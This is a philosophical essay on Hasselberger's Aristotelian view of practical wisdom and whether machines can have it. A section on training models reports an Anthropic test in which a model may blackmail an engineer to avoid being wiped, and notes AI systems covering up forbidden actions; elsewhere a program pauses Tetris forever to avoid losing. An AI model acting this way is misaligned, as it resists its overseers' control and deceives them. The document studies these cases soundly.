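# William Hasselberger on practical wisdom and why machines lack it

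## Practical wisdom as skill and perception without rules

Practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, is sound judgment about how to act and live well, including which ends are worth having. The philosopher William Hasselberger defends an Aristotelian account on which a wise person sees what matters in a situation, often at once, much as a practised sailor reads the wind, and nobody can write that ability down as a set of rules. Hasselberger regards common sense as the everyday form of this judgment and has argued that existing artificial intelligence lacks it. The claim to examine is that machines lack practical wisdom because of the kind of thing practical wisdom is.

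Hasselberger is an associate professor of political studies at the Catholic University of Portugal and directs its Digital Ethics Laboratory. Hasselberger's account of virtue and skill comes from two papers, *Knowing More than We Can Tell* (2017) and *Propositional attitudes and embodied skills in the philosophy of action* (2018). The work on machines includes *Ethics beyond Computation* (2019), in the journal Social Research, the essay *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* (2021), and papers written with Micah Lott of Boston College, starting with *Where lies the grail?* (2023). The 2017 and 2018 papers concern human agents, so any argument that applies their conclusions to machines is partly a reconstruction.

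### Wisdom, cleverness and skill

For Hasselberger and Lott, a wise person has sound judgment about how to conduct a human life as a whole. Aristotle uses "cleverness" for the ability to find the means to any end, good or bad. A fraudster who works out the quickest way into a pensioner's bank account is clever. Wisdom also requires good ends and a sense of how much each matters relative to the others. Cleverness is also of little use for many important ends, because nobody can say in advance exactly what achieving them would consist in. Hasselberger and Lott mention being a good father. Reading to a child at bedtime is part of being a good father, rather than a step towards it in the way that buying a ticket is a step towards a journey, and seeing this takes judgment about the end itself.

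Technical skill falls short of wisdom for a different reason, its limited scope. A surgeon can be skilled at an operation without knowing whether a ninety-year-old patient should have it. Aristotle noticed another difference, in how we judge deliberate mistakes. A pianist who plays a wrong note on purpose to make a child laugh is no worse a pianist, but a person who is cruel on purpose is worse than one who is cruel by mistake.

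The comparison between virtue and skill is old. Aristotle wrote that people become builders by building and become just by doing what is just. The skill model of virtue is the view that virtues resemble practical skills in how people learn them and in the knowledge they give. In *Virtue as a Skill*, Stichter sets out weaker and stronger versions of this view. Linda Zagzebski holds only that skills assist the virtues, Aristotle saw parallels of structure, and Julia Annas treats virtues as actual skills of a special kind. Hasselberger calls virtues "akin to" skills in carpentry, sailing and musicianship, which commits him to the parallels and perhaps to nothing stronger.

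Aristotle compared virtue to skill but did not call it one, partly because a skill produces something, such as a house, whose worth does not depend on how it was made, whereas the worth of a good act lies in doing it. Stichter replies, following the philosopher Ernest Sosa, that we value a ballerina's dancing as an exercise of her skill and would value the same steps less if she made them by accident. So virtue should be compared with the skill of a performer rather than that of a builder.

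### Why no rulebook is enough

Aristotelians liken virtue to skill rather than to the mastery of a theory because they think moral knowledge is uncodifiable, meaning that nobody can state it in full as rules that a person without judgment could apply correctly. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell 1979) gives the classic modern argument, which starts from kindness. A kind person reliably behaves kindly when the situation requires it, and does so because the situation requires it, unlike a lioness who defends her cubs from instinct. The kind person must therefore be aware of the requirement. McDowell describes this reliable awareness as a sort of perceptual capacity. The term "ethical perception" refers to this capacity to see at once what matters morally in a particular situation, often without deliberating.

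Even a sensible rule can fail to replace that capacity. At a meeting, Rui presents figures prepared by Joana, the most junior person in the room, and accepts the directors' compliments as if the work were his own. Teresa, who is chairing, has always followed the rule that one should not embarrass a colleague in front of others, which would require her to keep quiet. A good person in her position would see that she should speak up, because Joana's right to the credit matters more than Rui's embarrassment. So Teresa remarks lightly that the analysis was Joana's and puts the next question to her.

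In McDowell's own, less detailed version of the case, one person will be upset, someone has a right, and one should act on the right. The obvious fix is to add an exception for cases where someone's right is at stake. But if Joana had asked Rui to keep her name out of it because she is about to leave and wants no attention, speaking up would be a mistake. A further exception for waived rights would fail when a junior employee waives hers because she is afraid of her boss. Each exception also adds a word like "waived" or "afraid" that takes judgment to apply, so the finished rulebook would help only readers who already had much of the judgment it was meant to provide.

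McDowell expects the same of any code, "however subtle and thoughtful one was in drawing up the code". On the opposing picture, a person making a moral judgment deduces what to do from a universal principle and a fact about the case. McDowell thinks this picture appeals to people because of a prejudice that consistent judgments, such as Teresa's, must be guided by some formula. He responds with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil told to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008. Nothing the pupil had said or written before then ruled this out. So even where a formula exists, grasping it is not like having an inner mechanism that guarantees the right continuation.

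The pupil's case removes a reason for thinking that ethics *must* have a formula, but it doesn't show that ethics lacks one, since arithmetic does have a formula. To conclude that ethics has none, McDowell relies on Aristotle's remark that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and on the reader's experience of cases like Teresa's. That experience is fairly good evidence. A defender of principles can reply that promises and rights always count for something, and that principles record what counts. But such principles leave the weighing to judgment, and the weighing was the part that nobody could codify. Hasselberger takes moral knowledge to be uncodifiable in the 2017 paper, and in 2019 he made an Aristotelian argument of this kind against "morality algorithms".

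### Knowledge without deliberation

Teresa heard the compliments, saw what was going on and spoke within a few seconds, without deliberating. The 2017 paper is about quick action of this sort, and its title echoes the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we can know more than we can tell. Hasselberger finds a puzzle for skill models in "the non-deliberative character of much skillful and virtuous activity". Roughly, if virtue is a kind of knowledge, a virtuous person acts well because she understands the reasons for acting that way, and applying that understanding seems to require thinking. Yet good people often act well with no thinking that they could report, and they seem to need less of it as they gain experience. Either they reason without being aware of it, or their actions do not come from knowledge.

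Julia Annas, a philosopher who works on ancient ethics, keeps reasons central to her account of virtue. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), she compares the exercise of virtue to the reasoning of someone who farms, builds or plays the piano. Stichter's *Ethical expertise* (2007) lists three marks of a genuine skill on Annas's account: an expert can teach it, it has unifying principles that the expert grasps, and the expert can explain what she does. In a passage that MacIver (2021) quotes, Annas writes that a learner in virtue has to understand what she is doing well enough to do it for herself and to improve as she meets new challenges. The learner reaches this understanding by giving and receiving reasons, which Annas contrasts with "the non-rational picking up of a knack".

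On Annas's view, Teresa once learned why it is wrong to take credit for another person's work, and she can explain her remark in the meeting if a colleague asks afterwards. She could say that Joana did the analysis, that the directors were forming a view of who was good at the job, and that it would have been unfair to let the mistake stand. She need not use this ability to explain while she is acting, so the speed of her remark does not refute Annas. The requirement that she be able to explain herself is harder to defend, because plenty of tactful people can say little more than "it didn't seem right". Teresa may have no answer if the colleague asks why she spoke then and not a minute later. Stichter points out that a distinction of Gilbert Ryle's can separate skills from knacks without requiring an explanation. People tie their shoelaces in much the same way every time, whereas they exercise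 a skill in endlessly varied ways. By this test, Teresa's tact is a skill whether or not she can explain it.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher best known for criticising early artificial intelligence, denies that such actions rest on reasons. According to van Grunsven, in *Two Forms of Deliberation*, Dreyfus holds that our basic everyday actions are non-conceptual, non-rational and free of self-awareness. Learners may need rules, but experts cope without them. On this view, Teresa responds to the tension in the room as an experienced driver responds to a bend in the road. She constructs her explanation to the colleague afterwards, and it may have little to do with what moved her. This fits the speed of her remark and her silence about its timing, but not what she was responding to. A driver can see a bend, but Teresa could not tell from the look of the room who had written an analysis or whether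 its author had agreed to give up the credit. It is hard to see how anyone could be sensitive to these facts without the concepts of authorship and consent. McDowell opposed Dreyfus on this question, holding that concepts and rationality permeate everyday action, and van Grunsven sides with McDowell.

Hasselberger rejects both answers, calling Annas's account intellectualist and Dreyfus's anti-intellectualist, and proposes a view meant to keep what is true in each. It rests on a distinction between propositional knowledge, which a person can set out in statements, and a broader conceptual understanding used in skilled action. He supports this view with Wittgenstein's remarks on what people discern before they reflect. A well-known example from Wittgenstein, which Hasselberger may or may not use, illustrates the distinction. Someone who knows the height of Mont Blanc can state it, but someone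 who knows how a clarinet sounds can recognise it *as* a clarinet without being able to say how it sounds.

On this view Teresa sees Rui *as taking credit* for Joana's work. She could not see that without the concept, which both describes what Rui is doing and finds fault with it. Philosophers call such concepts thick, and Hasselberger's 2021 essay lists many, including betrayal and generosity, through which people perceive the human world. Using this later essay to interpret the 2017 view is a reconstruction. So Annas is right that Teresa understands what she is doing and can say something about why, and Dreyfus is right that she did not reason her way to it and cannot fully explain it. She cannot state how long a silence was too long, or how light a remark was light enough. But she could *show* it by repeating the remark in a tone that would have humiliated Rui, and anyone with some tact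 would hear the difference.

This seems the best of the three answers, though "broader conceptual understanding" may only name the gap between the other two. To show that it is more than a name, we need some sign that a person is using concepts, other than the ability to make statements. Teresa's case suggests one: if Joana later tells her about the request to Rui, Teresa will see that she misread the situation and in what respect, and nobody corrects a reflex in that way. A follower of Dreyfus could still insist that Teresa starts using concepts only when she is corrected. Most of the evidence on either side consists of descriptions of what acting feels like, which philosophers who prefer laboratory research on expertise find weak. *Comments on Stichter's The Skillfulness of Virtue* contains the complaint that rival skill models rely on an outdated 1980 theory by Dreyfus and Dreyfus or on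 the speculations of ancient philosophers, with Annas as the example. A view that draws on Wittgenstein and on the experience of acting is open to much the same complaint.

### Intelligence in the action itself

If understanding can guide a quick remark without any reasoning beforehand, where is that understanding? A common view in the philosophy of action places it in Teresa's head, among the causes of the remark. On this view, she believes that Joana deserves the credit, wants her to have it, and forms an intention that makes her mouth move. *Motor intentions and non-observational knowledge of action* puts the standard version bluntly, as the view that an action is an "intrinsically mindless bodily movement" caused by an intention.

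In the 2018 paper, Hasselberger argues against propositionalism, the assumption that everything mental in an action lies in inner states that trigger the movement, so that the thinking can always be separated from the bodily activity. Following Ryle and Wittgenstein, Hasselberger argues that mentality can be part of what a bodily action is, so that the action is itself an exercise of practical understanding. Hasselberger tries to show this by describing skilled actions in detail.

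The meeting shows why this is attractive. Teresa's intention to say that the work was Joana's is compatible with a remark that crushes Rui and with one that spares him. The difference is in the pitch of her voice, the pause before she speaks and where she looks. Defenders of the standard view usually hold that an intention specifies an action only down to the level of the agent's habits and skills, which would make Teresa's tact mindless. That seems wrong. They can respond by adding finer intentions, one for the pause and another for the pitch. But then Teresa has many intentions that she could not put into words, and the original picture, in which inner states with a definite content make sense of the movement, is less simple.

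The 2018 argument also helps with the 2017 puzzle, although connecting the two is again a reconstruction. If understanding can be in the action itself, we need not suppose that hidden reasoning precedes every quick and decent act. The argument helps less with machines, because showing that intelligence *can* lie in skilled bodily action does not show that it must, or that something without a human body lacks it. Hasselberger and Lott do not claim otherwise. They write that what matters is whether a machine can show the same sort of practical intelligence as a person, whatever its underlying processes or materials.

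### Virtue in degrees

McDowell's standard for virtue is demanding. When courage requires a virtuous person to stay despite danger, the danger is "silenced", in his term. She does not see it, here and now, as any reason to leave, not even one outweighed by her reasons for staying. Someone who has to fight down the urge to run shows self-control, which falls short of virtue. McDowell also argues that the virtues form a unity. Nobody can be fully kind without also being fair, because full kindness includes knowing when a right matters more than someone's feelings, and the same reasoning extends to all the other virtues.

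Master carpenters sometimes spoil joints, good sailors get frightened, and a person can handle a boat well in harbour but poorly in open water. If virtue resembles skill, we should expect good people to make mistakes, feel temptation, and be better in some parts of life than in others. An Aristotelian who accepts the skill model must therefore explain how it fits with the idealised picture of a virtuous person without these flaws.

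Stichter answers that full virtue is rare because expertise is rare. Research on expertise suggests that it takes about ten years, or 10,000 hours, of deliberate practice, meaning practice at what one cannot yet do, with feedback on errors. Most drivers become competent and few become experts, but traffic law requires only competence, and morality might reasonably require the same of most adults. Vigani (2021), in *Beyond Silencing*, defends the ideal more directly, arguing that immunity to temptation is humanly possible because it depends on how the virtuous person construes the situation. This has some plausibility, since most people left alone with a friend's wallet do not consider taking the money. The unity of the virtues is harder to defend. The rarity of expertise explains why few people become perfectly kind or perfectly fair, but it gives no reason to think that a person must have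 both virtues to have either.

Hasselberger can give up these ideals, since the skill model of the 2017 paper needs neither silencing nor unity. But doing so complicates the claim about machines. If good judgment comes in degrees and can be present in some areas but not others, then whether a machine has any of it is no longer a simple yes-or-no question. Hasselberger and Lott ask whether a care robot might have something like "domestic-care wisdom" while being unable to cope elsewhere, and they leave the question open. Their own definition gives them grounds to answer no, because it makes practical wisdom a matter of judgment about life as a whole. Stichter, in *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills*, similarly treats wisdom as going beyond expertise to include an understanding of how one's various practices fit into a good life. On that reading, neither a robot nor a person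 could become wise just by acquiring more competences in particular areas.

### Checking what nobody can state

People build expertise through feedback from results that don't depend on their opinion, as when a sailor misjudges the wind and soon finds out. Schuster (2023), in *The Skill Model*, uses this point to pose a dilemma for virtue ethics. Skills are an informative model of good practical reasoning only where there are standards, independent of the performer, for what counts as doing well. Many virtue ethicists deny that acting well has such standards and say that it is whatever the virtuous person's good reasoning settles on. They must either accept independent standards or lose much of what the comparison with skill was supposed to explain.

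The worry is also practical. An interviewer who "just sees" that a candidate with a foreign accent will not fit in may feel as certain as Teresa did, and as immediately. Asking for reasons is one of the main ways of exposing such prejudice, and this is the best argument for Annas's insistence on an account. McDowell accepts that reasons can run out. A course handout on the later part of the 1979 paper, *Virtue and reason III* (2019), describes the hard cases in which one person can only tell another, "You just don't see it." McDowell takes this to count against the deductive picture, on which the other person would merely have failed to work something out, but the prejudiced interviewer can give the same answer when asked for reasons.

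Hasselberger writes of limits to what people can articulate, but they can still articulate a good deal. Teresa can give some of her reasons, and her colleagues can check those, beginning with who did the work. Joana and Rui can tell her how the remark struck them. Over the years, the people around her learn whether her judgments hold up, as hospital staff learn which doctor is good at spotting a rare disease. But the doctor's judgments are checked against a laboratory test, while Teresa's are checked against the judgment of other people, which someone could also question. This checking is circular, but it involves many people and does sometimes expose prejudices.

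If nobody can fully state what Teresa knows, nobody can list what a machine has failed to learn. A machine that made her remark with the same timing and tone would pass any test of the remark that her colleagues could give her. To show that machines lack practical wisdom, one therefore has to point to cases where their judgment visibly fails, or argue that having judgment takes more than getting cases like Teresa's right.

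## Can moral judgment be turned into an algorithm?

*Ethics beyond Computation*, published in the winter 2019 issue of Social Research, is the earliest of Hasselberger's known papers to apply an Aristotelian view of judgment to machines. It is about "morality algorithms", attempts to write moral norms into software, such as the "death algorithm" that would choose whom a self-driving car hits when a crash is unavoidable. Hasselberger asks whether algorithms can capture the structure of moral judgment, and whether people should rely on them to make decisions. Answering one question does not settle the other, just as most people should write their own love letters even though a program might write better ones.

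### What the car would need to know

Hasselberger argues that many of the inputs to a moral judgment can't be quantified, including the relevant features of a situation, its context and the proper criterion for judging it. Suppose a self-driving car's brakes fail, and it can either carry on into five pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. Its sensors can supply speeds, distances and the number of people, but an engineer still has to decide which other facts count. It may matter that the pedestrians are crossing against a red light, but it matters much less if a police officer has just waved them across. Even people who agree on the facts can disagree about whether the right choice depends on minimizing deaths, on what the carmaker owes a passenger who trusted the car, or on refusing to steer at anyone.

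One way to look for a criterion is to ask the public. Prospect (2018) described an international team that gathered data from 233 countries on whose lives people think self-driving cars should put first. An engineer can learn from such a survey what people prefer, but the majority can be wrong. It would not be right for cars to spare executives before homeless people just because most respondents wanted it.

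Camera images and sentences both reach a computer as numbers, so they are "quantifiable" in one sense, and a machine can take in the red light, the police officer and much of the context. Hasselberger's point is more plausible if it means that moral considerations have no common scale on which a program could add them up. For example, nobody knows how much of Rui's embarrassment equals Joana's right to the credit. But this is mainly an objection to programs that add up scores assigned by engineers, and programs don't have to work that way.

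Hasselberger also considers the outputs, contrasting doing something by formula with doing it from an understanding of what is good, worthwhile or justified. Two nurses in an emergency department might use the same points system to decide who sees a doctor first. One just follows the points, while the other knows that they exist to catch people who will die if they wait. On most nights both nurses produce the same list, but when a patient with a low score turns grey and stops talking, only the second nurse has a reason to ignore the score.

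In this example, the difference in the nurses' understanding eventually shows in what they do. If such a difference always shows in action, a machine that handled the unusual patients as well as the second nurse would deserve the same credit. Someone who denies the machine that credit must hold that acting by formula is defective even when it never leads to a mistake. Hasselberger's contrast is compatible with both positions.

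### From uncodifiable judgment to machines

Together with the view that moral knowledge is uncodifiable, the point about inputs suggests a short argument against moral machines. Its arrangement in premises is a reconstruction, since Hasselberger's own summary of the 2019 paper does not set it out in this form:

1. Moral judgment is uncodifiable.
2. An algorithm can work only with codified rules or inputs.
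3. Therefore no algorithm can judge morally.

*The 2023 Elson Ethics Lecture* (St George's House, 2023) clearly states the thought behind the second premise. It defines algorithms as wholly determinate procedures that "require no resort to judgment in their operation". If every step is mechanical, it seems that the programmer must have done all the judging beforehand, as the designer of a tax form does.

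That is a fair description of a program made of hand-written rules. But a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and uses simple arithmetic to turn an input into an output. Engineers give the network an example, measure how far its output is from the one they wanted, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. They write the rules for the arithmetic and the adjustments, but they don't have to write any rules about embarrassment or credit. If a network learned to handle meetings as Teresa does, its skill would be stored in the weights, and no engineer could translate them into a list of principles by reading them.

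The second premise is therefore true of rules for calculating but false of moral rules, which are what the first premise is about. Once we separate the two kinds of rule, the conclusion no longer follows.

A defender can try to repair the argument by strengthening the first premise to say that no procedure of any length could match a wise person. The premise has to be this strong because the weights and the arithmetic are instructions that a clerk could carry out with a pencil, using no moral judgment. If the results were as good as a wise person's judgments, morality would be codifiable, though at enormous length. But the example of the meeting shows only that a rulebook short enough for people to write and read keeps running into exceptions, and a procedure with a trillion numbers may not have the same problem.

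Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, gives a mathematical argument for the stronger claim, aimed at machines that infer moral principles from cases. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Passamonti recasts moral problems as questions for an algorithm and argues that this "halting problem" puts moral reasoning out of a machine's reach. But Turing's proof rules out a method that settles every case, and people have no such method either. Teresa decided within the few seconds she had, and a programmer can give a machine a time limit too.

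### Learning from cases

Some philosophers see the first premise as a reason for optimism. One is Mario De Caro of Roma Tre University, in an abstract for the University of Gdańsk's 2025 conference on practical wisdom, *Phronesis in Theory & Practice*. De Caro begins from particularism, the view that moral judgments should rest on the specifics of a situation rather than on general principles. If good judgment works this way, a system that learns from data is better suited to it than one that follows rules. De Caro treats practical wisdom as four skills: moral perception, moral deliberation, moral motivation and the regulation of emotion. Since machines have no emotions so far, De Caro proposes building artificial wisdom on the first three. Motivation may be hard to separate from emotion, though, and De Caro accepts that the four-skill model still needs defending.

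Gounaris, Kosteletos and Kolliniati (2025), in *Virtue in the Machine*, are more cautious. They would call a low-risk system, such as a robot tutor, virtuous based on its behaviour, without claiming that it is literally moral. They think this is not enough for border control, where a system may have to choose between national security and the duty to protect asylum seekers. They hold that people must fix such a system's ultimate goal in advance because it cannot deliberate about such goals. A machine that is excellent at reaching goals that people have set for it has roughly what Aristotle called cleverness.

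In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons give the most direct reply to the appeal to learning. They argue that practical wisdom rests on neither rules nor generalisations. They use Aristotle's distinction between natural virtue, which consists of reliably good habits, and full virtue, which adds practical wisdom. Habits are regular, so a network might learn them in the form "in circumstances like these, this response is probably right". Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine could in this way become as moral as a "nice teenager", who means well but cannot tell when to make an exception to a rule.

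Groff and Symons describe a man who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day. He then gets the chance to hear a band he has wanted to see all his life, but the concert is too far away for him to return the same night. Many adults would forgive him for going, while a stern adolescent would insist that a promise is a promise. Groff and Symons expect that a machine, like the adolescent, would be unable to rank the promise against the concert. They explain the difficulty with an example from medicine, where respect for an individual patient can conflict with fairness to everyone who needs treatment. A network could learn each principle from its own set of examples, but it would need a third set to learn which principle takes priority in which cases, and that ranking might in turn have to be ranked against others.

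This regress starts only if the network learns the principles separately and then combines them. People don't seem to learn that way. A child who grows up among decent adults sees whole situations in which kindness and fairness are both at stake, and learns from them how the two compare. A network can also learn from whole situations, so the regress stops for the network wherever it stops for the child. The prediction about the geraniums also looks doubtful, because a current chatbot told of the problem is quite likely to suggest asking a neighbour to water them.

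Groff and Symons have a deeper argument, which is that practical wisdom is by definition a power whose exercise cannot be described by any regular sequence, whether certain or only probable. They deny that the trouble is the length of the rule, since the rule is short: do what the wise person would do. They recognise that their argument commits them to a metaphysics in which some powers do not reduce to regular patterns of cause and effect, and that it need not convince a Kantian or a utilitarian. A reader who thinks that human brains work by regular physical processes has a further reason to hesitate, because on this definition people might lack practical wisdom too.

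### Evidence from training models

Experiments can help answer whether a network can learn more than habits. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They used fictional dilemmas in which a model can pursue its goal by doing something plainly wrong. In one, the model learns from emails that a man named Kyle is about to have it wiped and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him.

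Across three tests of this kind, the model Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The team then trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, and the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1%.

The team got the same improvement from a set of examples that was about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of temptations and looked quite unlike the tests. Users in these examples described their own ethical problems, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice in line with Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why. This set also produced the best overall behaviour in a broader audit. Most of the benefit came from a final step, in which a model rewrote each piece of advice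 to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time.

This resembles Annas's contrast between understanding and a knack. The model learned little from examples of good conduct alone, but examples with reasons prepared it for situations unlike those in its training. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network can only repeat patterns it has seen. It is a weaker answer to Groff and Symons, because a nice teenager wouldn't blackmail Kyle either. The right answer in these tests is obvious and the difficulty is resisting temptation, whereas Teresa's difficulty was noticing that a sensible rule had stopped applying. Kutasov and colleagues add that they do not fully understand why several of their methods work, and cannot rule out situations in which Claude would still do harm.

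A later assessment from Anthropic, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as people intend, often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A defender of uncodifiability might see these failures as the expected result of learning habits without wisdom. They show that present training is unreliable, but not that judgment is impossible to train, because the skill model leads us to expect uneven virtue in people too.

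Lindsey raises a second difficulty, which is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. This makes a model's explanation of its choice, however good, weaker evidence of what guided that choice. Dreyfus had the same suspicion about the explanations given by people like Teresa.

OpenAI has also moved away from detailed instructions in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, the company writes that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can exercise good judgment where their instructions do not address a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version retires much of the detailed style guidance and adds a section on considering context carefully.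 OpenAI could have kept adding rules, but it has concluded that rules cannot cover every situation, much as McDowell would expect. It also hopes to train models to use judgment in the situations that rules do not cover, which makes sense only if the second premise is false.

The new Spec sets out aims that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully meet, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they do not teach what a model should do in difficult cases, where practical wisdom would matter most. The Spec also keeps firm safety boundaries and human oversight. Aristotle's wise person knows when to break a rule, but OpenAI has good reason not to give its models that much discretion, so even a model that met the Spec perfectly would not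 be free to act as a wise person does.

### Relying on machines that judge well

Even if training eventually produced machines with sound moral judgment, Hasselberger's second question, whether people should rely on them, would remain. In *Will Algorithms Win Medals of Honor?*, Hasselberger (2024) argues that handing intelligence analysis, the choice of targets and strategic decisions to AI may undermine the conditions in which soldiers and commanders develop courage, deep loyalty and practical wisdom. He asks what "technocratic" vices it might encourage instead. He also fears that citizens will come to see the military as an extension of technocratic power rather than as a civic institution.

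Aristotle's view that people acquire virtue through practice helps explain the worry that relying on machines will weaken human judgment. A young officer who has to decide whether a van approaching a checkpoint is a threat learns from judging such cases, sometimes with terrible consequences. If software labels the van and she only approves the label, she gets little practice. The better the software is, the less reason she has to question it, so human judgment could decline most in the tasks machines do best.

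Still, if the software mistakes fewer families for attackers than officers do, it would be hard to tell those families that officers should make the decisions because they need the practice. Similarly, soldiers whom machines keep out of danger have fewer chances to be brave, but nobody thinks this is a good reason to put them back in danger. An army might also make up some of the lost practice through training, as airline pilots do by practising flying by hand. *Robotic Virtue, Military Ethics Education, and the Need for Proper Storytellers* (Syse and Cook, 2023) discusses what ethics education an AI-driven military would need and includes prudence among the virtues it should teach. An argument from Aristotle cannot settle how much judgment soldiers would lose, which is an empirical question.

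Hasselberger's case is better for practical wisdom than for courage. Someone has to decide what the software is for, whether to switch it on and when to stop trusting it, and officers who have never judged for themselves will be bad at this. Russo (2026) reaches a related conclusion in *Implementing Wisdom*, that deep learning can help people understand and use practical judgment only if they have cultivated their own wisdom. OpenAI relies on human oversight, which is also only as good as the overseers' judgment.

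The self-driving car is a weaker case for keeping decisions in human hands. Nobody has time to deliberate in the last second before a crash, and the passenger is not exercising any virtue that the software could erode. The columnist in Prospect holds that there is no algorithm for ethics, but accepts that people will have to devise ethical algorithms for cars as "imperfect proxies" for human judgment. The people who write the car's policy can argue about it for months beforehand, which gives them practice in moral judgment. By contrast, a judge who hands sentencing to a machine gives up a decision that there was time to make.

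## Common sense as everyday practical wisdom

Hasselberger's 2019 paper is about moral decisions, such as whom a car should hit, while *Where lies the grail?*, which he wrote with Lott, is mostly about the everyday task of making an omelette. It appeared online in October 2023 and in an April 2026 issue of *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*. AI researchers often call "human-level" intelligence their Holy Grail, but Hasselberger and Lott think that much of the writing on AI is vague about what human intelligence is. They argue that it includes common sense, which they consider a modest form of practical wisdom. If they are right, no machine can match ordinary people without some of the judgment that wise people have in full.

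### More than a set of abilities

In 1958 the AI pioneers Newell, Shaw and Simon suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Kasparov could also make a sandwich, write a book and speak out against corruption in Russia, and Deep Blue could not. On what Hasselberger and Lott call the Swiss Army Knife Model, the machine just needs more abilities, because general intelligence is a large and varied collection of separate abilities. They find this model in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of human-level AI, which requires a machine to match a typical person in all practically important domains.

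A person with many abilities still has to choose which to use, as the owner of a pocket knife has to choose a blade. When a stranger on a busy corner asks a woman for directions, she has to decide whether to stop, then recall the route, put it into words, and perhaps cut it short because her bus is coming. A defender of the Swiss Army Knife Model can reply that choosing among abilities is one more ability, which a machine could learn. Hasselberger and Lott argue that nobody can define this ability separately from all the others, as one can define playing chess, because it consists in seeing which of them a situation calls for. They don't have to deny that a machine could learn it.

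The AI researcher Murray Shanahan also rejects the model and thinks general intelligence needs common sense and creativity. His example of creativity is a crow that bent a wire to reach food. The crow found a new means to an end it already had, whereas people also rethink their ends. Shanahan describes common sense as a grasp of everyday physics and psychology, which lets us predict the results of our actions. Hasselberger and Lott think this description leaves out the most important part of common sense.

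### The omelette and the fire

Someone who makes an omelette intelligently knows what she is doing, roughly how well it is going, and why it makes sense to do it now. She also picks means that both work and suit the situation. Selling her wedding ring would pay for the eggs but would normally be a foolish way to get breakfast. Hasselberger and Lott then imagine a cook who understands what omelettes are good for and makes them well, but who keeps cooking while the fire alarm sounds and the house burns down.

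The cook is good at efficient task-completion, which means achieving the result that counts as success in a narrowly defined activity, considered apart from its setting and from anything else one might do. But he fails at intelligent engagement in activity, which means deciding appropriately when, where, how and why to do something, given the situation, the nature of the activity and the alternatives. This requires what Hasselberger and Lott call holistic practical awareness, a grasp of what a situation means for action, both in its immediate setting and within one's life as a whole.

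The idea of a whole life is fairly ordinary. A guest at a dinner party may say "I'm teaching kindergarten" even though she isn't giving a lesson at that moment, and she may also be raising a child, saving for retirement and learning the piano at the same time. When she sees that this afternoon would be a good time to take her grandmother for a walk, she is responding both to the weather and to the place of that friendship in her life, and she may see it without deliberating. Teresa's remark in the meeting was quick and fitting in much the same way, although *Where lies the grail?* does not itself connect this awareness to Hasselberger's earlier account of virtue.

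AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, is like the cook. It would keep playing superb Go while a fire that anyone could have put out burned down the data centre housing its servers. It also can't judge when to go easy on a child who is learning, or when to give up games and do something else.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the cook can hear the alarm and AlphaZero can't. We wouldn't call a man foolish for playing on if he couldn't hear the alarm. Hasselberger and Lott concede that the limits of such programs may be obvious on reflection. A more telling example is their case of a program that learned to pause Tetris forever so that it would never lose. The program had all the information it needed, yet its strategy defeated the point of playing. The best test would be to give a machine news of the fire and see whether it kept playing.

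They also distinguish their point from a familiar engineering worry about "long-tail" events, which are individually rare but too varied to list. A self-driving car may meet a washed-out road, or people directing traffic by hand. A car that copes with all of these is still only completing its task, whereas a sensible driver can also see when the weather makes the trip not worth taking.

### From common sense to wisdom

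The argument connecting common sense with wisdom starts from the claim that common sense includes evaluative judgment about what matters here and now. Practical wisdom is this same capacity developed to excellence. So if human-level intelligence includes common sense, it already involves some of the evaluative judgment that wisdom perfects.

The cook is good evidence that common sense includes judging what matters. Even if he could predict exactly how fast the fire would spread and what it would do to him, he would have an excellent grasp of everyday physics but still lack common sense. Shanahan could keep the term for predictive knowledge, but he would then need another term for the judgment the cook lacks, and a machine as intelligent as a person would need that judgment too.

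A large part of common sense is ranking the things we care about as the situation changes. A follower of David Hume might say that the cook lacks only a desire, not an evaluative judgment. If he had the usual desire to stay alive, his predictions would get him out of the house. But people have many desires, and a list of them does not settle what to do in this kitchen today. Most of us would go back in for a child but not for a laptop. Some might go back for the only copy of a manuscript if the smoke were still thin.

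It is less clear what makes a ranking *appropriate*. Imagine a burglar who smells smoke while opening a safe. He leaves at once, calls the fire brigade from an untraceable phone, and gets home in time to put his children to bed. If deciding appropriately means serving one's own ends well, the burglar engages intelligently in burglary, and the capacity is close to what Aristotle called cleverness. If it means judging correctly what is truly worth doing, the burglar fails, yet few people would say that he lacks common sense. Hasselberger and Lott lean towards the second reading, since they describe common sense as a view of what really is important in a human life. Their best answer is probably that the burglar has plenty of common sense, including about fires and his children's bedtime, but lacks it about other people's property.

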